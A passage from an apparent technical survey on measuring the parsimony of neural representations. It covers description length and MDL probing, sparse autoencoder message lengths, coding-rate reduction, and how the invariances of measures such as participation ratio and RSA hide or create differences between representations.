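Bal repeated the test on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-chosen concepts. Only seven had a close match in the dictionary, and one of the seven matching entries never responded to its concept. A few entries were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so a researcher who assigned every concept to its nearest entry would badly misjudge how many separate features the autoencoder had found.

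## Description length: the cost of storing and reading a representation

Larger dictionaries usually yield more features, so a feature count needs a penalty to balance it. Description length provides one, measured in bits. By this measure, a representation is simple if a short message can convey both its dictionary and its activations. Researchers have used description length to measure how many bits it takes to store the activations and, separately, to read a property out of them.

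### Two-part and online codes

Both uses rest on the minimum description length principle, which Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald explains it in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with sequences of 10,000 bits. A one-line program can print a sequence made of 0001 repeated 2,500 times, but the shortest program for a sequence of coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the sequence. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter description possible.

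Predictions can be converted into bits. If a model gives probability p to the outcome that occurs, an ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on it, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.07 bits for p = 0.95. But the receiver can only decode the message with the same model, so the model has a price too. A two-part code sends the model H first and then the data given the model:

total length = L(H) + L(data | H)

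The best model minimises the sum. A polynomial with enough coefficients passes through every point in a dataset, which makes the second term tiny, but the coefficients then take up most of the message.

An online code, also called a prequential code, avoids sending the model. The sender and receiver both have the inputs, and they agree on a network, its starting weights and a training procedure. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the network on all the labels sent so far, then use it to encode and decode the next block.

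Suppose 400 binary labels are encoded in blocks of 100. The first block takes 100 bits because no model has been trained yet. If the models trained on the first one, two and three blocks give the correct labels in the next block probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the remaining blocks take 32, 15 and 7 bits, which brings the total to about 155. A final model that gives every correct label a probability of 0.97 could have encoded all 400 in 18 bits. The other 137 bits are needed because the model has to be learned from the labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area between the learning curve and the final loss.

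Researchers long treated this difference as the model's description length because the receiver ends up with both the labels and the model, but they had no proof. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the difference is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. The code used to describe the weights is based on how often the training procedure produces each set of weights. The difference also correlated at 0.9 or higher with the gap between training and test performance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

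The two kinds of code can support opposite conclusions about the same networks. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier compared an online code with a variational code, a refined two-part code that sends each weight only as precisely as necessary. Under the variational code, the networks that compressed the labels predicted them less well, which suggested that the best networks were too complex to compress the labels. But large networks compressed the labels well under the online code.

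### The effort of reading a property out

The accuracy of a probe, a classifier that predicts a property from activations, can be misleading, because a large enough probe may learn the task by itself. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations. With K possible labels, the online version is

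L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations, all earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and the sum covers all later labels. If the activations make the property obvious, the probe learns it from few examples and the message is short.

In the main test, a probe predicted each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, a control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all contexts, so a probe could only memorise the tags. Code lengths in the table are in thousands of bits.

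| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none gave the random tags a shorter code.

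They obtained similar results with a variational code, whose length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(label | activations)

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that both sides agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how many bits it takes to get from α to β. This code also removes units the probe doesn't need. For layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each and ended with 55 and 35 for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

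Code length also distinguished a trained network from an untrained one more clearly than accuracy did. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, a probe on layer 1 of the trained ELMo reached 97.8 percent accuracy, with an online code of 192,000 bits. When the weights above layer 0 were random, accuracy was still 95.7 percent, but the code length rose to 294,000 bits.

The method is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes description-length probes for language models, and *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code, with a control task, to a time-series model.

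A weakness of the method is that the ranking of two representations can depend on how many labels the researcher has. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show this in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, using a label that records whether a hidden subset of the input bits has an odd sum. One representation is a copy of the label with some errors, and the other is the raw input. If the copy is wrong 10 percent of the time, encoding each label takes 0.47 bits, however many labels there are. If the raw input has 100 bits, a suitable learner needs about 100 bits to identify the subset and none after that. The noisy copy therefore gives the shorter description with 150 labels (70 bits against 100) but the longer one with 1,000 (469 bits against 100).

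Whitney and colleagues propose instead fixing a target error and counting only the loss above it while the probe learns. The result then depends on the target, but no longer on the size of the dataset.

### The message length of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few dictionary entries, so it already resembles a two-part code. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, take this literally. The sender transmits the dictionary once, and then the active entries for each input. Sending those entries takes at most about

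L0 × (B + log₂ M) bits

where L0 is the number of active entries, B the bits needed for each entry's value, and M the number of entries in the dictionary. The term log₂ M pays for identifying which entry is active.

For a public GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 entries, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could hold one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, giving an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, but they appear to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006. The autoencoder still has the shortest message, though by a smaller margin, and the comparison favors it because it is allowed some error, reproducing only 93 percent of the variance.

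Under this formula, doubling the GPT-2 dictionary adds one bit for each active entry, so it shortens the message only if L0 falls from 65 to 62 or lower. The dictionary must also be stored, and at 7 bits per number its 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions take 134 million bits. Spread over a billion tokens this is negligible, but over 100,000 tokens it adds 1,344 bits per token, nearly doubling the message length.

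Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on handwritten digits by comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Wide dictionaries with few active entries learned something close to whole digits, and narrow ones with many active entries learned small fragments. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest message, and its entries looked like pen strokes. The researchers judged the strokes to be the most meaningful parts because many digits can share a stroke.

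Description length can also limit feature splitting. Suppose features P and Q are each present in 10 percent of inputs, and are either on or off. An autoencoder can use one entry for each, or three entries for "only P", "only Q" and "both". The three-entry version always has the lower L0, so selecting for sparsity alone would favor it. If the features are independent, however, it needs 0.954 bits per input, while the two-entry version needs 0.938. If they occur together in 8 percent of inputs, the three-entry version needs only 0.685 bits, so adding the combined entry shortens the description.

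This preference for combined entries is a problem if the goal is to find separate concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an autoencoder with few active entries can reconstruct better by mixing features that occur together. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove that requiring purer entries never reduces the number of active entries needed for a given error. They also show, under simplifying assumptions that include perpendicular concepts, that whenever the best autoencoder at a given L0 mixes concepts, a pure one needs a higher L0 to match its error. How much higher depends on how often the concepts occur together.

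Ayonrinde and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by requiring that a person can understand each entry separately. They choose the shortest message only among dictionaries that meet this condition. But a mixed entry can meet it too, since its contribution is still a separate vector. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says that the method gives some guidance against ever larger dictionaries, but that how to ensure the entries matter to the network's behaviour is an open question.

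A successor applies the same accounting to features that occupy more than one direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group dictionary directions into blocks that switch on together. With k of G blocks active, the message for each activation vector has four parts:

log₂(number of ways to choose k of G blocks) + values + remaining error + dictionary / N

where N is the number of vectors that share the dictionary. Blocks make the first part much cheaper. Naming 32 active entries out of 32,768 takes about 362 bits, while naming 8 active blocks out of 8,192, each with four directions, takes about 89.

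Fel and colleagues found that blocks gave shorter messages than single directions on DINOv3, a vision model, at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried. Blocks of two to four directions worked best, and even blocks with room for 16 used only about three on average. In another vision model, a single block covered curves of every orientation, which ordinary autoencoders had divided among many entries, each for a narrow range of angles. This supports the suspicion that dictionaries of straight directions inflate some feature counts because they have to split curves into pieces.

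The result depends on how much error is allowed in the message. Fel and colleagues chose the limit by degrading the activations until performance suffered. Classification and segmentation tolerated a loss of 20 percent of the variance, while depth estimation tolerated only about 10 percent. Blocks kept their advantage at both levels.

### Coding-rate reduction

Yi Ma's group made code length something to train on directly. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations via the Principle of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, start from an estimate of the bits per input needed to send activations X with a squared error of at most ε²:

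R(X) = ½ log₂ det(I + D/(Nε²) × XᵀX)

with N inputs and D units. For centred activations this equals ½ Σ log₂(1 + Dλᵢ/ε²), where the λᵢ are the covariance eigenvalues. Each direction costs bits in proportion to the logarithm of its variance, and directions with much less variance than the permitted error cost almost nothing.

Training does not simply minimise R, since a network could then map every input to the same point. It maximises the difference between the rate for all inputs together and the average rate within classes:

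ΔR = R(all inputs) − Σ (share of inputs in class j) × R(class j)

The activations have to be scaled to a fixed size first, because otherwise the network could raise ΔR by making them larger. Yu and colleagues prove that, given enough units and a small enough ε, the best solution puts the classes in perpendicular subspaces. Each subspace then has the highest dimension allowed for its class, with variance spread almost evenly. So the method rewards a representation in which knowing the class saves as many bits as possible, rather than the smallest representation, even though it comes from a theory of parsimony.

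In Yu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, this objective made a ResNet-18 network much more resistant to wrong labels. With 10 percent of the training labels randomised, it reached 91.2 percent accuracy, against 90.9 percent for ordinary training. With half of them randomised, it reached 84.3 percent, against 60.4 percent. They leave open why this happens. Directly maximising ΔR worked less well without labels, and they had to adjust the balance between expansion and compression to raise clustering accuracy from 57 to 68 percent. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents ΔR as its measure of a good representation.

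When the encodings are scaled to a total variance of 1 and the permitted squared error is 0.01, the rate R is 7.7 bits per input for the aligned and rotated encodings, 12.7 for the split encoding and 13.3 for the curved one. The ranking is the same as for the participation ratio because both measures depend only on the covariance eigenvalues. The curved encoding has a high rate because this code does not use the rule that links units 3 and 4 to a and b. A code that included the rule could send only a and b and let the receiver compute the rest. This would save more bits as the required precision increased.

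### How many units must be read together

Another kind of reading cost is the number of units an observer has to consult at once. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations based on Partial Information Decomposition*, divide the information that a layer carries about a label into pieces, according to which units or groups of units reveal each piece. If Πᵢ is the size of piece i in bits, and mᵢ is the smallest number of units that reveal it together, the complexity is

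C = Σ Πᵢmᵢ / Σ Πᵢ

C is 1 if all the information can be read from single units, and equals the number of units if none can be read without all of them. With a separate on-off unit for each of 16 labels, C is 1. Numbering the same labels in binary with four units raises C to 1.67, which is less than 4 because some of the information, such as whether the number is odd, is available from one unit. If the label depends on whether exactly one of two units is above a threshold, C is 1.89 rather than 2 because of the definition of redundancy that Ehrlich and colleagues chose.

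In a small network that classified handwritten digits, with three layers of five units, C fell during training and from each layer to the next, so single units became more informative. In the last layers of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, C plateaued or rose slightly early in training, but by the end it was also lower in each successive layer.

The measure is hard to apply to larger layers. Five units produce 7,579 possible pieces, and six produce more than 7.8 million. Combining units into groups of d keeps the calculation feasible, but the true value may then be between one and d times the calculated value. The activations also have to be coarse, because the information in continuous activations can be infinite. Ehrlich and colleagues used networks with four or eight activation levels.

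For the four encodings, we can use a simpler reading cost, the smallest number of non-zero weights in a linear read-out of both factors. The aligned and curved encodings need two, and the rotated and split encodings need four. Each weight takes 10 bits, 3 to identify it among the eight possible weights and 7 for its value, so the two-weight read-outs take 20 bits and the four-weight read-outs take 40.

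*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) gives a reason to care about this count. If a disentangled and an entangled representation differ only by an invertible linear transformation, fitting a predictor without a penalty gives the same result on both, but the disentangled one generalises better when the fit favours predictors with few non-zero weights.

### The choice of code

The rotated encoding costs more to read only because the code describes weights on the native axes. Suppose the sender and receiver had instead agreed to use the directions (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. The first two are the directions along which the rotated encoding stores a and b. The aligned and rotated encodings then swap prices:

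| Price | Aligned | Rotated | Curved | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding rate, in bits per input | 7.7 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| Read-out weights on the native axes | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Read-out weights on the new axes | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The curved encoding ties for the shortest description length in the second row and has the longest in the other two. The layer is the same in every row, so a representation's description length has no definite value until someone specifies the code. Sparsity and disentanglement depend on the choice of axes in the same way.

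Grünwald raises this objection against simple two-part codes in general. A hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, so the procedure risks becoming arbitrary. Using general-purpose programming languages partly answers the objection, because the length of the shortest program for any data differs between two such languages by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. But no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, and for small samples the constant may matter more than the data. The aligned and rotated read-outs differ by only 20 bits, far less than the length of a program that translates one language into another.

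However, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out, at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so a code that gives some predictors short descriptions must give others longer ones. Choosing a code therefore amounts to predicting which structures will occur, and that prediction can be tested on new data.

The usual reply to the objection is that description length at least makes the choice explicit. This is true of two-part codes. The formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues explicitly assigns B bits to each value and log₂ M bits to each position, so readers can recalculate the result with other assignments. They can find the mistake in the GPT-2 comparison this way.

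Online codes are less transparent because their assumptions are built into the training procedure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) accordingly defines the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. A probe whose training treats all directions alike would give the aligned and rotated encodings the same code length, while one whose training favours sparse weights could give the aligned encoding a shorter code. Readers cannot tell which kind of training was used if they are told only that the code was online.

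Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this dependence into their measure, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The output of a good pseudorandom generator looks like pure noise to such an observer, although a short program produces it. Their rough estimate is again the area between the learning curve and the final loss, but they look for data with a large area because it indicates more structure for a network to learn and perhaps reuse. A researcher comparing representations may instead prefer a small area.

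For representations, the most defensible code is one that matches the reader, whether that is the next layer or a person inspecting single units.

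## What each measure cannot see

Rotating the aligned encoding changes its sparsity, its disentanglement scores and how hard it is to decode, but not its participation ratio or intrinsic dimension. Every measure has a set of changes that do not affect it. Once we know that set, we can tell which pairs of representations must get equal scores, whatever the data.

### The invariance argument

The argument takes three steps:

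1. A measure is invariant under a class of transformations if none of them changes its value.
2. If one of these transformations turns representation X into representation Y, the measure therefore gives X and Y the same score.
3. If X and Y also differ in a way that matters for some purpose, the score cannot reveal that difference.

The only thing to dispute is whether the missed differences matter, since the rest is a definition and its consequence. But some measures miss far more than others:

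| Measure | Transformations that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | Any map that stretches distances by bounded factors |
| Error of an unpenalised linear read-out | Any invertible linear map |
| Participation ratio, effective rank | Rotation, uniform scaling, adding a constant to a unit |
| Hoyer score, Gini index | Reordering units and flipping signs, even differently for each input; uniform scaling |
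| DCI modularity and compactness (linear) | Reordering units, flipping signs, uniform scaling |

A map f stretches distances by bounded factors if there are positive constants c and C such that

c |x − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C |x − y|

for all x and y. The upper bound is the Lipschitz condition, which stops a map from adding dimensions, and the lower bound stops it from losing any. Between those bounds it can bend, shear and squash the cloud in any way.

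Several of these classes are nested. Every reordering of the units is a rotation, if rotations include reflections. Every rotation is an invertible linear map, and every invertible linear map stretches distances by bounded factors. So if two layers have the same participation ratio because one is a rotation of the other, they also have the same intrinsic dimension. Many pairs of layers that are not related by a rotation also have the same intrinsic dimension.

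### The four encodings side by side

| Measure | Aligned | Rotated | Curved | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Error of a linear read-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.94 |
| Coding rate, in bits per input | 7.7 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| Fraction of zeros | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Hoyer score (example dot) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| DCI modularity (linear) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
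| DCI compactness (linear) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Mutual information gap (10 bins) | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Non-zero read-out weights | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Intrinsic dimension does not distinguish any of the encodings, and no measure in the table clearly separates all four. The average lifetime sparsity of the live units differs across all four, but its values for the aligned and curved encodings, 0.250 and 0.255, are too close to distinguish with a small sample.

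Invariance explains some of these ties. It is why the aligned and rotated encodings tie on participation ratio, and why the aligned and split encodings tie on the Hoyer score. Other ties have different causes. For example, the aligned and curved encodings tie on modularity and compactness only because the predictor is linear.

The argument does not apply to representations outside a measure's class. These may get different scores, so an invariant measure can still respond to many changes in layout. The participation ratio, for example, changes when a representation is bent. For intrinsic dimension, the argument applies only to the true value, because nearest-neighbour estimates depend on the embedding.

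A difference in scores is more informative when the measure is invariant to more transformations. If two layers have intrinsic dimensions of 2 and 3, no rotation, linear map or gentle bend can turn one into the other, whereas two layers with different Hoyer scores may be rotated copies of each other.

The participation ratio uses centred activations, so it does not detect a shift in their mean. Adding 1 to every unit of the aligned encoding leaves the ratio at 2, but it changes the example dot to (1.8, 1.6, 1, 1) and lowers its Hoyer score from 0.60 to 0.07. A ReLU would erase the negative half of each factor in the original encoding but nothing in the shifted one. *Framed RSA* (2025) raises the same problem for representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how dissimilar a system's responses to each pair of inputs are, then compares these dissimilarities between systems. RSA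 discards the mean activation, and restoring it made it easier to identify brain regions from scans and layers of deep networks from their activations.

### Do networks settle on the same axes?

Rotation is the most studied case. If the native axes were arbitrary, a rotation-invariant measure would lose nothing of interest. We would then not expect the axes of two separately trained networks to match, even if their activation clouds had the same shape.

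Testing this requires a comparison that changes under rotation. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, start from two distances between activation matrices X and Y with equal numbers of units:

Procrustes distance = minimum over rotations Q of |X − YQ|

matching distance = minimum over reorderings P of |X − YP|

After both matrices are centred and scaled to the same size, each distance is zero exactly when an allowed transformation turns one matrix into the other. The Procrustes distance between the aligned and rotated encodings is 0. Their matching distance is 1, compared with √2 for two layers whose units are all uncorrelated. The "soft" version of the matching distance also handles layers of different widths, because it can split a unit's weight among several units in the other layer.

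Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activations and measured their similarity to another network's. They drew a random rotation Q and applied a fraction α of it, from α = 0, which leaves the native axes in place, to α = 1, which applies the full rotation. If Q turned a plane by 60 degrees, α = 0.5 would turn it by 30. As α grew, the similarity between two ResNet20 image classifiers trained from different random starts fell steadily in both early and late layers. It also fell steadily when the two networks had different architectures or had learned from different sets of pictures.

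A simpler demonstration used the first layer of the image classifier AlexNet, where many units detect edges. After a random rotation of the weights, the units showed hardly any sign of edge detection, but Procrustes distance and other rotation-invariant methods treat the two versions of the layer as the same.

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) applies tests of this kind to sight and hearing. It finds consistent axes between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. It also reports that these axes keep fewer neurons active, need less wiring to the next stage and help generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. If so, rotation-invariant measures miss part of what makes these codes parsimonious.

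### Partly meaningful axes in language models

Language models are a harder test because their residual stream has no ReLU or similar function acting on each unit separately, so its axes might well be arbitrary.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested 12 language models from six families, including three Mamba models, which are not transformers. They recorded each model's residual stream and compared it with three kinds of target: other language models, human brain activity and labelled properties of language. For each comparison, they followed the same procedure:

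1. On one part of the data, match each target unit to the single model axis that correlates with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
2. On data held out from the matching, compute the correlation for each matched pair and average over the target units.
3. Rotate the model's activations by a fraction α of a random rotation and repeat the matching, using ten random rotations in all.
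4. Search for the rotation that gives the highest score, as an estimate of the best possible alignment.

A random rotation would not change the score if the axes were arbitrary, and no rotation would improve it if the axes already lined up perfectly with the target.

The researchers compared models on 627 sentences, with Pythia-160M as the reference. The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference is small, but the correlation fell in all 12 pairs. Two Pythia-160M models trained from different random starts agreed most closely, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation about as much as in the other pairs. Whatever makes the axes recur therefore doesn't seem to depend on sharing an architecture.

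The brain data came from nine people who read the same sentences in a scanner, in two experiments. The targets were voxels, small blocks of brain tissue, in areas that respond to language. A full random rotation lowered the average correlation by about 17 percent in one experiment (from 0.065 to 0.054) and about 27 percent in the other (from 0.071 to 0.052). All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments. Noise helps explain the low correlations, since a voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.09 and 0.13 on average.

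The third set of targets tested whether single axes align with properties people have named. Three were yes-or-no judgements of whether an invented word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a word belongs to a stated category. The others were people's ratings of words.

| Property | Native score minus random score | Models with a higher native score | Score of the best shared rotation |
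|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The best rotation scored higher than the native axes for every model and every target. The gap was large for comparisons with other models and with named properties, and smaller for the brain data. When De Varda and colleagues used all the language-responsive voxels instead of the most reliable ones, the random, native and best axes scored 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. The native axes were about a third of the way from random to best in both. The researchers therefore call the native axes "partially canonical".

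The best rotation is a demanding standard, however. A single rotation did as well on all 23 named properties as a separate rotation for each, but a model has hundreds or thousands of axes, so a rotation can point one axis at each property and still have most of its axes left over. The gap therefore shows that training did not align the axes with the researchers' list of properties. It is weaker evidence about whether the axes suit the features that the model itself uses.

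The matching method lets several target units share the same partner. Khosla and Williams criticise this because a very wide network offers so many candidates that it appears similar to everything. That should not affect the difference between native and rotated axes, since rotation leaves the number of units unchanged. How the method treats the sign of a correlation matters more. When de Varda and colleagues required matched units to correlate positively, the effect in the second brain experiment became marginal. They trace this to the late layers of one model, GPT-2 XL, where all the units vary together in the same direction.

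Two further results suggest that the native axes are not just an accident of the matching. The researchers fitted linear read-outs for the named properties and measured how unevenly the weights were distributed over the units. In every model, the read-outs relied on fewer units on the native axes than after random rotation. The researchers also followed five sizes of Pythia through training, comparing pairs of models trained from different starts. The native axes' average advantage was 0.003 at the beginning, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000.

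Since the advantage grows during training, the architecture alone can't explain it. One possible cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the native axes differently from other directions. Another possibility is that units in the residual stream get their responses from the perceptron units that write to them. Unlike residual stream units, perceptron units have a function applied to each one separately. De Varda and colleagues leave testing both explanations to later work.

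Activation functions can create special axes in small networks. In a controlled experiment in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained autoencoders on small pictures with an activation function that acted along chosen directions instead of the units' own axes. Bird then swept a narrow cone through activation space and measured the share of activations inside it at each position. The activations clustered around the chosen directions and showed no alignment with the units' axes. The units' axes are therefore special only if something in the network or its training makes them so. In a network like Bird's, a sparsity measure computed on the units would give a misleading result.

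### Comparing networks with three visual pathways

The choice of invariance can also change a scientific conclusion. Neuroscientists distinguish three pathways in the brain's higher visual areas: a ventral one for recognising objects, a lateral one for motion and social information, and a dorsal one for guiding action. But networks trained only to recognise objects seemed to predict activity in all three about equally well.

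Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) suspected in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* that rotation-invariant comparisons were hiding the difference. Their alternative, sparse component alignment, first breaks a table of responses to pictures into 20 components. The components' responses and weights cannot be negative, and because this constraint applies to particular axes, the result depends on those axes. For every pair of pictures, the method then records whether both produce their strongest response in the same component. It averages these records over 50 repetitions and correlates the brain's averages with the network's.

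In simulations, rotating the data lowered the alignment score, and larger rotations lowered it more, while RSA still rated the rotated data as highly similar to the original. The researchers then compared networks with brain scans of four people who had each viewed 10,000 pictures. A trained AlexNet had these scores:

| Method | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction of brain activity | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
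| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse component alignment | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Linear prediction gives the ventral pathway no advantage. Sparse component alignment gives it a score three to four times as high as the other pathways, whose scores are close to an untrained network's. This fits the network's training, since the ventral pathway is the one that recognises objects.

Marvi and colleagues conclude that rotation invariance keeps standard methods from detecting this difference, but their results don't fully support that. RSA is rotation-invariant, yet its ventral score is still more than one and a half times the other two. They also matched the components of the brain and the network one to one, which depends on the axes as well, and found only modest similarity in all three pathways. Some of the contrast must therefore come from how the method groups pictures, not only from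 its sensitivity to axes.

Khosla and Williams had reached a similar conclusion using soft matching. Linear prediction ranked four image classifiers much the same way for all three pathways. Soft matching gave higher scores for the ventral pathway than for the other two, and there it scored convolutional networks above transformers. Soft matching depends on the axes in a different way from the previous method, so their agreement about the ventral pathway makes the result more credible.

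### The next layer can undo a rotation

The main defence of rotation invariance is that a rotation need not change what the next layer computes, because that layer's weights can absorb the inverse rotation, as with the word vectors of a language model. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) sets out the reasoning for comparisons between networks. Two networks can hold the same information in clouds of activations that have the same shape but lie on different axes, and requiring their units to correspond would exaggerate the difference between them.

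Khosla and Williams reply that this overlooks functions such as the ReLU. A linear layer can easily read the rotated encoding, but no ReLU layer could have produced its negative activations. So the defence holds for questions about what the next layer can read, but not about how the present layer computes its activations.

The defence is also much weaker for intrinsic dimension, because a linear layer cannot undo every map that stretches distances by bounded factors. The four encodings are unusually convenient because a weighted sum recovers either factor from any of them. If a layer instead stored a factor along a loose spiral, the intrinsic dimension would still be 1, but the next layer would need nonlinear steps to unwind it. Intrinsic dimension therefore misses differences that affect the next step of the computation, whether or not rotations matter.

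### When inputs have no preferred axes

A measure that depends on the embedding can err in the opposite direction, showing a difference between codes that work equally well. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows how this happens when the inputs have a symmetry.

Their simplest example is a layer of four units that represents a direction θ on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to its own preferred direction θᵢ:

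activation of unit i = max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ))

The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, starting at an arbitrary angle φ. At φ = 0°, the layer is the split encoding of points on a circle, with its units in a different order. Turning all the preferred directions by 45 degrees gives different activations:

| Input direction | φ = 0° | φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
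| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |

The inner product of the two rows is 0 at φ = 0° and 0.5 at φ = 45°. RSA starts from similarities like these, so the two layers differ under RSA. RSA is invariant to rotations of the activations, but turning the preferred directions does not rotate the activations. Yet the starting angle on a circle is arbitrary, and a linear read-out recovers the direction perfectly from either layer.

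Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version of this equivalence. Suppose the symmetry leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, the correct answer turns with the input, and turning both the answer and the prediction leaves the error unchanged. Then turning the code and its read-out together gives the same average error. This holds even with standard kinds of noise in the units. But the similarities between inputs stay the same only if the turn acts on the activations as a rotation, and in most nonlinear codes it doesn't.

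Disentanglement scores have the same problem. If we take the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle as the factors, linear DCI modularity is 1 at φ = 0°, where each unit encodes one factor, and 0 at φ = 45°, where every unit encodes both equally. When all directions are alike, the choice of these two factors is arbitrary, and so the difference in modularity is arbitrary too. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth observe that alignment with axes may itself be ill-defined in such cases.

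Measures of the cloud as a whole are less sensitive to φ. If the inputs cover the circle evenly, changing φ gives each input the activations that another input had before. The cloud then contains the same points in the same proportions, so its participation ratio, intrinsic dimension and average sparsity stay the same. With only a few test inputs, average sparsity can still change with φ. For directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the average Hoyer score is 1 at φ = 0° and 0.59 at φ = 45°.

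The effect shrinks quickly in wider layers. When the number of units n is a multiple of four and each unit responds to half the circle, the largest change in normalised similarity is

(2/n) × tan(π/n)

This is 0.5 for four units but only 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. However, the effect returns when units respond to a narrower range of directions, and training can also bring it back. In a layer of 15 units, noisy training made the units collapse onto four directions, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four of them. The layer then behaved much like the four-unit example.

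To test the effect on pictures, the researchers trained 1,000 autoencoders on rotated copies of one handwritten character. They estimated the angle φ for each network and compared the networks using centred kernel alignment, another rotation-invariant method. The further apart two networks' angles were, the lower their similarity score, with a correlation of −0.91. The angle had almost no relation to how well a network reconstructed the pictures.

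The equivalence holds only for tasks that respect the symmetry. If a network has to distinguish upright characters from tilted ones, the vertical direction is special and φ matters. The dot in the running example also has preferred axes, because its picture is square rather than round, and the corners set the horizontal and vertical apart from other directions. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth therefore say that a measure's dependence on φ can be either a fault or an advantage.

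### Choosing an invariance

A suitable measure stays the same under the changes that are irrelevant to the researcher's question and responds to the rest. The same pair of layers can therefore call for different measures:

| Question | Changes to disregard | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| How many variables locate a point on the cloud? | Any bounded stretching | Intrinsic dimension |
| What can an unrestricted linear read-out recover? | Any invertible linear map | Error of a linear read-out |
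| What is the shape of the cloud that the next layer receives? | Rotation | Participation ratio, Procrustes distance |
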